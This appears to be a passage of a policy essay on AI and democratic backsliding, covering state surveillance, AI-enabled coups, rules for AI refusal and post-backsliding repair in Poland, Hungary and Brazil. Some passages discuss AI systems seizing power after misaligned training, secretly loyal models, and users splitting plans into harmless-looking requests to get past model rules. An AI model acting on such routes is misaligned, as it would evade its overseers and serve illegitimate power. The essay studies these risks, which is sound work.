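| System | Where | Purpose | What the study reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads car licence plates | Police give vague reasons for searches, which makes audits ineffective |
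| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects in public places | Operators have wide discretion, and procedures vary |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Looks for welfare fraud | Developers found bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the city dropped it |
| Sfera | Moscow | Recognises faces in the metro | Authorities had used it to detain 141 people over protests by 2022 |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combines police, medical, location and other records | Officials use it to select Uyghurs for detention |
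| Lavender | Gaza | Suggests military targets | Analysts reportedly checked a target for about 20 seconds |

Moscow's Sfera system shows how a government can use a convenient service against its critics. The city presented it as a modern way to pay metro fares, but police used it to find people who had attended protests. Many of these people reported being arrested just before major holidays, before any protest had begun. A 2022 Russian law on biometric data exempts the security services and the police from its restrictions.

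The Xinjiang system collects data with advanced image recognition but uses fairly simple rules to decide whom to detain. A government with enough data and police therefore doesn't need the newest AI for mass repression.

Sania and colleagues found some of the same weaknesses in the systems of democracies and autocracies, including widely shared data and human checks that existed mainly on paper. They conclude that regime type does not fully explain whether a country's systems have these weaknesses. But they looked only for features that could help repression, leaving those that restrain it for later research, and they did not measure whether any system reduced protest or kept a government in power.

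The Amsterdam case shows why the restraints matter. The city tested its system for bias, published the results and gave the system up. It is the only one of the six systems that officials formally dismantled. But outside review does not always end a system's use. Independent researchers criticised how British police used their facial recognition vans, and police forces have continued to expand their use of the vans.

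### Surveillance under elected governments since 2025

Hungary is the most direct case of an elected incumbent threatening protesters with AI. The law behind the 2025 ban on Budapest Pride also let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned events. Participants risked fines of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. The threat backfired. A record crowd turned out that June, including many people who had never attended Pride but came to defend the right to assemble. Police announced in July that they would not punish the participants.

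A €500 fine is more frightening at a march of a few hundred people, where each of them is likely to receive one, than at a march of a hundred thousand. Facial recognition can identify everyone in the larger crowd, but the government still has to decide whether to punish that many voters ten months before an election.

Surveillance in the United States has been less visible. In November 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests, based on search records from Flock's licence-plate network. Some agencies may have been investigating ordinary crimes at a demonstration, and a search doesn't prove that police punished anyone for protesting. But drivers had no way of knowing who was looking them up. Sania and colleagues add that informal sharing of the data lets federal agents get around state laws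 that restrict access to it.

Foreign students have faced a more open threat. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was using AI to find student visa holders whose social media appeared to support Hamas, so that it could cancel their visas. In September, a federal judge ruled that the administration's wider policy of arresting and deporting foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment. But students who lose their visas can't wait for a court to rule in their favor. Noncitizens are much easier to intimidate than an opposition party, because the government can expel them and they can't vote.

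None of these cases shows AI silencing a national opposition. They do show that elected governments will try the technology on protesters and critics, which previously had to be inferred from China's example. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a 2023 working paper by Beraja and co-authors, found that both autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy facial recognition from China, and more so in years of unrest.

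### The ruler's information problem

A ruler who silences his critics also loses a source of accurate information. Journalists and opposition politicians tell him about failing hospitals or dishonest officials, often before his own staff dare to. *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that AI makes this problem worse. Software learns from what people write and do, which is misleading when they are frightened. If nobody complains online about a policy, a system that monitors opinion may report that the public is content. Officials may trust the report more because it comes from a machine and appears objective.

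One reasonable objection is that secret surveillance could give a ruler better information than a free press does, because people are often more honest in private messages than in public. This works only while they think their messages are private. Once a scandal like Pegasus breaks, they write more carefully, and the government learns less from reading their messages.

Misinformed autocrats can make bad decisions for decades and stay in power if nobody can replace them. Being misinformed is more dangerous for an incumbent who has to hold elections, because he may allow a fair count if he is sure he will win. Friendly pollsters helped Fidesz's leaders overestimate their support, and AI that gave them the answers they wanted could have made them even more confident.

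### Companies that refuse and opponents who use AI

Governments often depend on private companies for surveillance, and a company can withdraw. In December 2024, Amnesty International reported that Serbian authorities had used tools from Cellebrite, an Israeli company, to unlock the phones of journalists and activists, and in some cases had then installed spyware. Two months later, Cellebrite stopped some of its Serbian customers from using its products. NSO built limits into its Pegasus spyware, but they did not protect Poland's opposition. The limits stopped Polish services from using Pegasus against several countries, including Israel, the United States and Russia, according to Rzeczpospolita.

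A company's refusal matters less when the government can use a model that anyone can download. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that were using ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring anti-China protests in Western countries. The tool appeared to run at least partly on Llama, Meta's freely available model, so the ban could not disable it.

Opponents can use AI too. After Venezuela's disputed election in 2024, the authorities arrested journalists as well as protesters. Reporters from about twenty outlets then had two AI-generated presenters, La Chama and El Pana, read their news on video, so that no journalist had to show their face or use their voice. Connectas, a journalism organisation based in Colombia, ran the project cheaply from outside Venezuela. Hiding journalists' identities in this way could not protect a reporter whose source was under surveillance.

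In Pakistan, the party of the jailed former prime minister Imran Khan used an AI copy of his voice to deliver speeches he had approved from prison. Candidates backed by his party won more seats than any other group in the February 2024 election, although rival parties formed the government. Nobody knows how much the speeches helped, since Khan was already very popular. But a jailed leader can now address voters in a copy of his own voice, as long as his lawyers can carry out notes and his supporters can get online.

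These uses of AI help opponents speak, while a government's main advantage is in surveillance. Both sides can make a video for almost nothing, but only the government has the tax records, the street cameras and the power to arrest.

### Does evidence from autocracies apply to an incumbent who faces elections?

The Chinese results apply only in part, because they concern street unrest, while people in Poland and Hungary removed their governments by voting. Cameras can identify protesters but can't show how anyone votes if the ballot is secret, so people too frightened to protest can still vote against the government. Surveillance therefore does less damage to an opposition that can win elections than to one that can only protest.

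An elected incumbent also has more to lose than an autocrat if its surveillance is discovered. China's leaders do not have to hide that they watch the population, but PiS had to mislead judges and deny its surveillance, and its opponents then used the scandal against it. An incumbent with tighter control of the courts and television would have less to fear, so AI surveillance is more dangerous late in democratic backsliding than at the start.

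Surveillance could do the most harm to the relatively few people a campaign can't easily replace, such as candidates, donors, local organisers and journalists' sources. A government that could compare phone records, building passes and document logs with little effort might identify insiders such as Magyar's sources before they could leak anything. Others would be more reluctant to talk to reporters as a result. There is no public evidence that Fidesz had such a system, but the technology already exists.

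More capable AI could also reduce the work involved in tax cases like the one against Doğan enough for a government to bring them against every small news site, and most of those sites could not afford lawyers like Doğan's. As with the prosecution of rival candidates, the government would still need officials and judges to cooperate.

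## Could AI replace the officials and soldiers whose refusal stops a power grab?

An incumbent who has silenced his critics still depends on the people who carry out his orders. Two of Brazil's three armed forces commanders refused to help Bolsonaro stay in office, and some South Korean officers delayed or ignored orders on the night of martial law. Their reluctance would have mattered less if machines could have done their jobs. No leader is known to have seized power by replacing people with machines, so the evidence consists mostly of results from early military trials and arguments about future systems.

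### How the argument works

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the best-known version of this argument in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups. They argue that a leader needs many people's cooperation to seize power. If machines could do those people's work, the leader would no longer need them, and their threat to refuse would lose its force.

The last step works only if the machines obey the leader even when he breaks the law. Davidson and his co-authors describe how this could happen without anyone planning a coup. During a crisis with a rival power, a military buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers also train them to follow the law. In the rush, nobody settles which instruction takes priority when the two conflict. Some of the robots may therefore obey an illegal order later.

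A leader would not have to automate the whole army to seize power. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Partial automation could also help a leader seize power. Suppose a plan fails if any one of 20 key people refuses, and each is 90% likely to obey whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If software that always obeys replaces 15 of them, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. This calculation is rough, because in real plots officers watch one another and a leader can often replace someone who refuses. But he can also choose the remaining five people for their loyalty, so it may understate what he gains.

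### Paperwork and police work

A leader needs officials and lawyers to prepare decisions, police to find and detain people, and armed forces to overcome resistance. AI can already do much more of the first job than of the other two.

Even simple software can take officials out of a process. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, compared welfare recipients' reported income with averaged tax records and sent out debt notices, mostly without an official examining the case. Staff who had once checked each discrepancy could no longer catch mistaken debts. The number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The method was unlawful, and in 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. The scheme was not a political attack, and a court challenge helped to end it. But an incumbent could use the same design against people he wanted to punish,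 and a language model could handle much messier records than Robodebt did.

Laws usually allow only a particular person to take the decisive step. A language model can draft an arrest warrant in seconds, but in most democracies a judge has to sign it. An incumbent with a large majority could change that rule, as backsliding governments have changed many others. He would probably find it easier to automate tax penalties or business licences first, because that would look like an ordinary efficiency measure.

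Police have to find people and then physically control them. AI has made finding them much easier, but no police force is known to use robots to make arrests. Holding a struggling person without badly hurting him is hard for a machine, and killing him is easier. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives carried by a remote-controlled robot. An incumbent who replaced his police with the machines available in 2026 would therefore have to use or threaten much more violence than an arrest requires. He would also lose the appearance of legality that backsliding depends on.

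### South Korea's unmanned forces

South Korea is automating part of its army because its population of young men is shrinking. The active-duty force fell from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). In April 2026, Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back announced a plan to cut the number of troops at guard posts along the North Korean border from about 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040, with AI-based surveillance making up for some of the loss. The other troops will stay in the army but move to bases further back, and will go forward in an emergency (Yun, 2026, *South Korea plans major cut to frontline troops*).

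The army told parliament's defence committee in October that it will form the first specialised border guard units in October 2027 and plans to finish an AI system for controlling guard operations by 2033, according to 세계일보's *육군 'GOP 경비여단' 창설 추진...군단별 DMZ경계작전 일원화*. The guards will receive legged robots and reconnaissance drones for surveillance, as well as attack drones and remotely controlled weapon stations.

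The South Korean army's trials of squads that combine soldiers and machines have not yet reduced the number of soldiers in a squad. The first experimental squad, set up in July, has four fighters and four operators for the drones, robots and vehicles, according to Seoul Shinmun's *미래 전장 대비 ‘유무인복합분대 실증부대’* (2026). An ordinary squad also has eight soldiers. The army plans to extend the trials to a company in 2027 and a battalion in 2028.

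*Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* (Bahk, 2026) describes an exercise in Yangpyeong on 14 October. Drones sent live video to a command post, where an AI system recommended weapons and a battalion commander then decided whether to fire. Drones and robots went ahead of the troops through a simulated minefield, but soldiers got out of their vehicles to fight through the last enemy position.

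Most planned uses of legged robots are less warlike. A defence ministry research centre that opened in October will train them to clear mines, dispose of bombs and check for dangerous chemicals (Jhoo, 2026, *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*). The ministry has also considered using Hyundai's robots for surveillance and logistics, but only in noncombat roles (Shin, 2026, *South Korea Exploring Using Hyundai Robots as Army Numbers Fall*). But the army intends to test humanoid robots as guards at its bases.

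Autonomous attack is more advanced. *드론 18대 줄줄이 발사…미군 무인 '군집 공격' 시험* (이, 2026) reports that at a US Army test in Germany on 12 November 2026, an unmanned ground vehicle launched 18 drones, which attacked their targets autonomously. Hitting a target on a training range is much easier than telling a legislator from a journalist in a crowd.

Forces stationed near the border have taken part in a South Korean coup before. In December 1979, General Roh Tae-woo brought troops from his front-line division into Seoul to help Chun Doo-hwan seize power. A commander could send drones and ground vehicles to the capital, though not fixed weapon stations.

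### The night of 3 December with more automation

The technology of 2026 could have helped Yoon Suk Yeol with several parts of his plan if it had already been in place and set up to accept his orders when he declared martial law.

| Task | What software or machines could have done | Who would still have had to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the operation | Worked out timings, routes and orders without a large staff | Commanders who received the orders |
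| Clearing the helicopters to fly | Approved the flight automatically | Pilots and the troops on board |
| Justifying the seizure of election servers | Written a legal argument | Officers willing to act on it |
| Finding politicians to arrest | Tracked phones and searched camera footage | Police or soldiers to detain them |
| Cutting off phones and broadcasters | Shut down services remotely, if the state already had access | Usually engineers at private companies |
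| Keeping legislators out of the Assembly | Cancelled entry passes and watched the fence | People to stop anyone who climbed over |
| Removing legislators from the chamber | Very little without lethal force | Soldiers |
| Governing after the Assembly's vote | Some routine paperwork | Ministers, the civil service and the rest of the army |

AI might have helped the plotters most with planning, which would not have required robots. A good planning system could have found the problems with airspace and gates without dozens of people learning about the plot.

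If the helicopters had been cleared automatically, special forces would have reached the Assembly at about 11 p.m., 40 minutes earlier than they did, when many legislators were probably still on their way. Soldiers might have locked the chamber before 151 members got inside, and Yoon could then have prevailed in the first hours without ordering anyone to drag a legislator out.

But the soldiers would have had to hold the doors against legislators and a growing crowd in front of television cameras. Armed drones could have threatened people outside or in the chamber. If the crowd had ignored the threat, someone would have had to choose between backing down and killing elected politicians on live television. The rest of the army would then have had to decide whether to accept what had happened. With the machines available in 2026, Yoon would have needed fewer people to cooperate before midnight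 than he actually did, but about as many afterwards.

### Doubts about the machines

Physical automation is slow. South Korea's defence minister spoke of 110,000 drones by 2029, but his ministry then revised the figure to about 60,000, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SKorea Says to Train 500,000 'Drone Warriors' to Counter NKorea*. After a mine injured three soldiers near the border in September 2026, the army chief, General Kim Kyu-ha, wanted robots to take over such missions. But he acknowledged gaps in the technology and warned that a robot might wander across the border and cause an incident, Bahk reports in *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (2026). Hanwha Aerospace, whose ground vehicle should enter service in 2028, hopes to have vehicles that can carry out missions fully autonomously by 2035, according to Choi Ran's *땅·하늘·바다에도…사람 대신 무인체계가 등장하는 시대* (2026),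 though this is a manufacturer's goal and may well slip.

Forethought replies that AI could speed up its own development and then weapons design, so progress could be much faster than past military projects suggest. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 once factories make enough of them, though robots would first have to become far more capable. If that acceleration doesn't happen, Korea's timetable is a better guide.

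An incumbent might not need to wait for a robot army, however, because guarding a building is easier than clearing one. In January 2025, Yoon's security service kept investigators out of his residence for a time. Armed machines could make such a standoff last longer, and Forethought warns that a head of state could abuse military procurement to build a personal guard. Police could still surround the building and cut off its supplies if they remained willing to oppose the incumbent.

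People also have to maintain and direct the machines, and they could refuse. Operators make up half of Korea's experimental squad. The army wants to change this, and a senior general said he wanted one person to control several machines, though Bahk quotes no timetable. *South Korean Army seeks to adopt AI, robotics in combat support* (Hwang 2026) reports that the army is also looking at AI and robots for maintenance, logistics and medical support. Even if mechanics are still needed, a strike would take days to ground most of the drones, and Yoon's attempt was over in about six hours. Mechanics have more power over a ruler who must stay in control for months.

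Several agencies and companies may share control over military AI, which would make it harder for one person to misuse. Deciding how to use robots at the Korean border, for example, involves the army, the defence ministry, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the United Nations Command. Shared control protects the public only if the software enforces it. A law requiring four signatures makes little difference if the president's account can override all the others. Forethought adds that someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else might take over machines they had no authority to command, especially if many of the machines ran the same software.

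A plotter could not be sure that AI systems would follow his orders precisely. Forethought suggests that if developers failed to give a system the goals they intended and nobody noticed, a coup that relied on it might succeed for a while before the system seized power for itself. A careful leader might therefore hesitate to trust AI with weapons. But this unreliability offers the public little protection, because a system that goes beyond its instructions may still carry out illegal orders.

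### Rules that would make AI refuse

If human refusal becomes less important, developers could try to build refusal into AI systems. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that AI agents should refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when the people they work for tell them to. The law could impose such duties on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person. The scholars mainly fear "AI henchmen", which would serve their masters loyally without a human official's fear of prison. They consider such agents most dangerous inside government.

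An AI system that followed the law might have refused some of Yoon's orders. South Korea's constitution does not let martial law suspend the legislature, so an order to empty the chamber was plainly unlawful. The request to fly military helicopters over the capital was harder to judge, because a system that saw only the request might have taken it for a real emergency. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it because nobody would tell him what the flight was for. Developers could make the system follow the same rule and reject such flights when they are unexplained, but that would make it harder to respond to a real attack.

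An AI that obeys the law would do much less to stop backsliding, because the incumbent can change the law. It would have helped carry out Türkiye's judicial changes after the 2010 referendum, because voters had approved them. It would also have redrawn Hungary's electoral districts.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. The constitution also prohibits Claude from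 helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, whatever the justification.

These tests could catch some lawful steps towards one-party rule, but applying them takes much more judgement than following the law. The "regime uncertainty" that divides human oppositions would be just as difficult for an AI system. The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainstream models, and the company says some specialised ones do not fully fit it.

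Other developers have made narrower promises. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, rules out their use for mass surveillance, persecution or undermining participation in civic life. But a company can change its own rules much faster than a parliament can change a law. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

Written rules can also fail in practice, because users can still trick models into breaking them and a plotter could divide his plan into harmless-looking requests. Forethought suggests that companies review activity across many conversations, since searching for weaknesses in an election system may be part of either defending or attacking it. These safeguards don't constrain a government that retrains a freely available model to stop refusing. Someone might also train a model to be secretly loyal to one person,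 in which case its published rules would give false reassurance.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A contract can also limit what a government does with AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. In later negotiations, it sought assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that the department wanted access for all lawful uses. The talks failed, and in early March 2026 the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Defence contractors must now certify that they do not use Anthropic's models in their military work.

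Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had acted illegally and wanted to make an example of the company for criticising it. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority did not question Anthropic's motives but held that the designation depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic admitted to building restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would add more and disable functions the military needed.

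Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed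 panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute shows how weak one company's conditions can be, although it did not involve a power grab and the Pentagon accepted that the law limits how it may use AI. The department could remove Claude because it had other suppliers. Within days of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department, which it said ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. If the September ruling stands, a developer that designs its AI to refuse some requests in a constitutional crisis may give the government grounds to exclude it.

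### Who should decide what AI refuses?

The Pentagon's argument has merit beyond this case. Voters cannot remove an AI company's executives as they can a government, and a company that builds refusals into a widely used model could obstruct lawful policies it disliked. The problem would be worse in countries that buy their AI from abroad. A firm in California might decide which of the Brazilian or South Korean government's emergency measures were legitimate.

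Human officials refuse orders too, and most are unelected. But they decide separately, each with some knowledge of the situation, and one colonel's mistaken refusal affects one order. Copies of the same AI model are likely to make the same decision. A plotter therefore cannot get around good rules just by looking for a more obedient copy, but bad rules may cause every office that uses the model to fail in the same way at once.

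Legislatures could answer part of the objection by writing the most important refusals into law. A law could, for instance, require any AI system that controls weapons to reject orders to act against parliament. It could also bar companies from adding other political conditions to military contracts. Forethought also recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could require approval from several senior officials, a judge might be able to veto them, and the military could buy its systems from several independent developers. An incumbent with a large majority could repeal such laws, but he would have to do so publicly before he could use the systems to seize power.

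Somebody would also have to check that the refusals worked. Independent testers could give a system the orders of 3 December one at a time, with only the information available at each moment, and record which ones it carried out. They would need many other scenarios, because a developer who knew about a test could train a model to pass it. The testers should answer to parliament or the courts as well as the executive, because they would be testing whether the system refuses the executive's orders.

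The company's veto is also limited, because a government can still ask people to do a job that software refuses, and they can judge the order for themselves. This works only while the state employs enough people who know how to do the job. An army with few trained soldiers could not fall back on them if its machines wrongly refused a lawful order, and few soldiers would be left to object if the machines obeyed an unlawful one.

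## Why is rebuilding hard after the incumbent leaves, and could AI make it harder?

When a defeated leader leaves office, his successors inherit the state he shaped. Poland's government has been trying to repair the courts since December 2023, and Hungary's new government took office in May 2026. Brazil's courts stayed independent under Jair Bolsonaro, but his movement still rejects election results. AI has had little to do with these difficulties so far, but it could add to the problems a future government inherits.

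### Why recoveries fade

Bianchi and colleagues reviewed 30 cases between 1990 and 2022 and found three common obstacles. The most visible is authoritarian holdovers. Bolsonaro, for example, added 438 military personnel to senior government posts. After Sri Lanka's 2015 election, President Sirisena promised to make the oversight bodies independent again, but his predecessor's loyalists still worked in them and could obstruct him.

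The winners may also decide to keep the powers they inherit. Alliances against an incumbent who is eroding democracy usually include politicians who mainly want office, and even sincere reformers find strong powers useful once they govern. Zambia's Hakainde Hichilema began by decriminalising criticism of the president. As the economy stayed weak and people grew frustrated, his government stopped opposition parties from organising and introduced a cybercrime law so intrusive that the US embassy warned American citizens about it.

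The third obstacle is that the world has become less favourable to democracy. By 2015, Western governments and international organisations were spending more than $10 billion a year on supporting democracy abroad. They have since cut that funding heavily, and leaders who dislike Western conditions can turn to China, Russia or the United Arab Emirates. Voters have become less demanding too. El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, has imprisoned about 2% of the population under emergency rule, and his approval rating exceeds 80%.

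These explanations fit the cases, but they don't show how much each obstacle matters. Almost none of the recent recoveries lasted, so Bianchi and colleagues had few successes to compare with the failures.

### Poland: a majority without a president

Donald Tusk's coalition could pass laws in the Sejm, but it was 28 seats short of the three-fifths needed to override a presidential veto in a full chamber. President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, remained in office until August 2025.

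The new government's first test was the public television broadcaster, TVP. PiS had given the power to appoint TVP's managers to a council whose members would serve until 2028, after the next parliamentary election, and Duda was unlikely to sign a law replacing it. So on 19 December 2023, six days after taking office, culture minister Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz used company law to dismiss TVP's management, acting for the state as its owner. TVP's news channel went off the air the next day, while PiS politicians occupied its offices. When Duda vetoed funding for public media, Sienkiewicz put the public broadcasters into liquidation, which let them keep operating under people he had chosen.

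The government pointed out that the Constitutional Tribunal had found fault with PiS's appointment system in 2016 and that PiS had ignored the ruling. But the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish group that had criticised PiS's control of TVP, doubted that company law allowed a minister to do this. PiS had started its own takeover in January 2016 with a law that let a minister hire and fire the heads of public television and radio, and the new managers also owed their jobs to a minister.

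The courts have proved much harder to repair. The National Council of the Judiciary (KRS) nominates judges. Judges used to choose most of its members, but in 2017–18 PiS gave that choice mainly to politicians. Poland's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the new council was not impartial or independent, and the European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in 2021. About 3,000 judges were appointed through the new council, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026). They have been deciding cases for years, so simply declaring their appointments invalid would cast doubt on many divorces, debt rulings and prison sentences.

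In October 2026, the Sejm passed a bill meant to avoid this. According to TVN24's *Karol Nawrocki zawetował ustawę praworządnościową*, it would have cancelled the council's nominations from 2018 to May 2026 and vacated those posts. Those who had been judges in another court would have returned to their old posts, though they could have kept working where they were until new competitions took place. Litigants could have reopened past cases only in limited circumstances.

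Duda's successor, Karol Nawrocki, who won the 2025 election with PiS support, vetoed the bill on 30 November. He argued that the constitution protects judges from removal, and that nobody can restore the rule of law by constitutionally doubtful methods. Justice minister Waldemar Żurek accused him of guarding PiS's legacy in the courts. Żurek also noted that the European Court of Human Rights had just resumed work on more than 1,600 cases arising from PiS's changes, as reported in Interia's *Prezydent zawetował ustawę praworządnościową, Żurek komentuje. "Pan Nawrocki śmieje się z Polaków"*. In Rzeczpospolita's *Będą kary i nie ma złudzeń. Co czeka Polskę po wecie prezydenta* (2026), some judges call the veto a catastrophe that will bring heavy fines, while others say it saved the courts from paralysis.

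Nawrocki has a point about the judges. Lawyers who wanted a judicial post in those years had no other council to apply to, and the bill would have moved many of them out of their posts before anyone had examined their individual cases. By Nawrocki's own account, though, some would have lost office and others would have returned to earlier posts. His argument also does not explain his February veto of a bill that would have let judges choose the council's members again, reported in Rzeczpospolita's *Prezydent zawetował reformę Krajowej Rady Sądownictwa. Co dalej z polskimi sądami?* (2026). That bill concerned who sits on the council rather than the judges it had already nominated.

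The coalition partly worked around the February veto. The PiS rules still let the Sejm pick the council's judges, so it picked new ones in May, after assemblies of judges around the country gave their opinions on the candidates. Coalition parties nominated 13 of the 15 judges. The new council has more support among judges than the old one, but the law still lets a parliamentary majority choose its members.

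Nawrocki also vetoed changes to the electoral code in October, a year before the next parliamentary election. One change would have let the National Electoral Commission adjust the number of seats in each district every year without a new law. The commission had asked for updated seat numbers in 2014, 2021 and 2022. He objected to officials moving seats by announcement and to changing the rules so close to a vote, according to TVN24's *Nowela Kodeksu wyborczego. Jest decyzja Karola Nawrockiego*. As of early December 2026, the disputed judges remain in their posts. Żurek says he has a "plan B" but won't describe it yet.

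### Hungary: a majority that can change the constitution

Péter Magyar's Tisza party governs alone and has the two-thirds majority it needs to amend the constitution. In September, Carothers (2026) judged in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* that the news was good overall, despite some stumbles. The government had closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz created to intimidate civil society groups. It had also set up an agency to recover stolen public assets and was joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud involving EU money. Carothers expects the agency to recover assets slowly, partly because Fidesz had made much of its corruption legal.

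Two other measures were more controversial. Magyar's government suspended news on public media, and it amended Hungary's constitution to remove the president. The constitution already had a procedure for removing a president who broke the law, but that procedure left the final decision to the Constitutional Court, whose judges Fidesz had chosen.

Supporters call this restoration, because Fidesz's majority had elected the president and public television had favoured Fidesz throughout the campaign. Critics say Magyar is repeating Orbán's methods. In a close precedent, Fidesz's new constitution ended the term of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka, three and a half years early. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that Hungary had violated his rights, because he had lost the post after criticising the government's judicial reforms.

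Orbán and Magyar both had the votes to do what they did, so legality alone can't distinguish the two cases. A better test is whether the new government also limits its own power. Removing an opponent's appointee strengthens the majority, while giving the opposition a real say in choosing the next president or the head of public television would weaken it. Another test is whether the government changes the electoral system, which now favours Tisza. Unlike Tusk, Magyar can't blame a president if reforms never happen.

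### Brazil: another rejected result

Lula had fewer captured institutions to repair, and the Supreme Court was able to try his predecessor, Jair Bolsonaro. In September 2025 it sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years in prison for attempting a coup. He was under house arrest by the next election.

The American support that had helped Brazil in 2022 did not last. In July 2025, President Donald Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods and cited Bolsonaro's trial as one reason.

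Bolsonaro's son Flávio, a senator, ran against Lula in October 2026. He led the first round 47.0% to 45.2%, but Lula won the runoff on 25 October 51.8% to 48.2%, a margin of about 4.4 million votes. Flávio said it was "impossible to recognize the results" and promised to seek an annulment, according to The Standard (2026).

He objected to a decision on polling day. Lula's party said a lack of buses was keeping people from voting. Shortly after polls were due to close at 5 p.m., Supreme Court justice Cristiano Zanin, who had once been Lula's lawyer, extended voting by two hours. Some polling stations had already shut, and their voters could not come back. Officials had counted 345,054 votes before they paused the count, according to O Dia's *Flávio diz que vai pedir anulação da eleição após derrota* (2026).

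Flávio had reason to complain about a late change that applied only to some polling stations. But his own party had also asked for more time because of bad weather in some areas, and Jornal de Brasília's *O próprio PL inviabilizou pedido de anulação da eleição. Entenda* (2026) reported that by the next day the party had made its annulment plan unworkable. Imirante's *Ministros do TSE avaliam que pedido de Flávio Bolsonaro para anular eleição* (2026) reported that members of the electoral court thought the extension had not changed the result. To change it, the extra two hours would have had to give Lula a net 4.4 million votes.

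Flávio left the country two days after the runoff. Justice Alexandre de Moraes had cancelled his passports in a money-laundering investigation after police warned that he might flee. He crossed into Argentina by road and flew on to the United States, which had just given him a visa. Trump called the election "really strange" and did not endorse the result, although the Organization of American States did (AP, *Flávio Bolsonaro flees Brazil through Argentina*, 2026). In Miami, Flávio called himself "president-elect" (Pagliarini, *The Fugitive From Brazil*, 2026). He says he is escaping persecution and is ready to return for a new election (Ámbito, *La Corte Suprema de Brasil confirmó las restricciones contra Flávio Bolsonaro*). On 30 November, a Supreme Court panel rejected his appeal over the passports (The Rio Times, *Brazil Court Keeps Passport Ban on Senator*, 2026).

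This was less dangerous than 2022, because the losing candidate did not command the armed forces and 27 parties recognised Lula's victory. But the trial had not convinced enough of Bolsonaro's supporters of his guilt to stop nearly half the voters from choosing his son. Bianchi and colleagues had warned in 2025 that the coup prosecutions were straining relations with the military and doing little to reduce polarisation. The prosecutions may still have deterred officers from helping another plot, but such deterrence is hard to observe.

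The courts' role also makes their decisions easier to attack. Moraes led investigations into Bolsonaro's movement, oversaw the coup case and is now handling Bolsonaro's son's case. His rulings may be right, but to Bolsonaro's supporters they look like those of an opponent. How judges treat complaints against the winner will be one sign of their independence. The opposition party Novo says Lula used 35 government measures in 2026, many of them creating or expanding social benefits, to win votes. The electoral court let Novo's case proceed but had not ruled on its merits by early November. Rios (2026), in *TSE admite ação do Novo contra Lula e Alckmin*, counts twelve other cases against Lula's ticket.

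### Slow repairs and shortcuts

A government that follows the rules its predecessor wrote may run out of time, but one that breaks them weakens the respect for law that it is trying to restore. Bianchi and colleagues add that rule-breaking by democrats may make later backsliding easier. Poland's government has faced both problems. It respected the president's veto of the judges bill and after three years has gained little by doing so. It took over public television within a week, but in doing so gave PiS an argument for doing the same if it returns to power.

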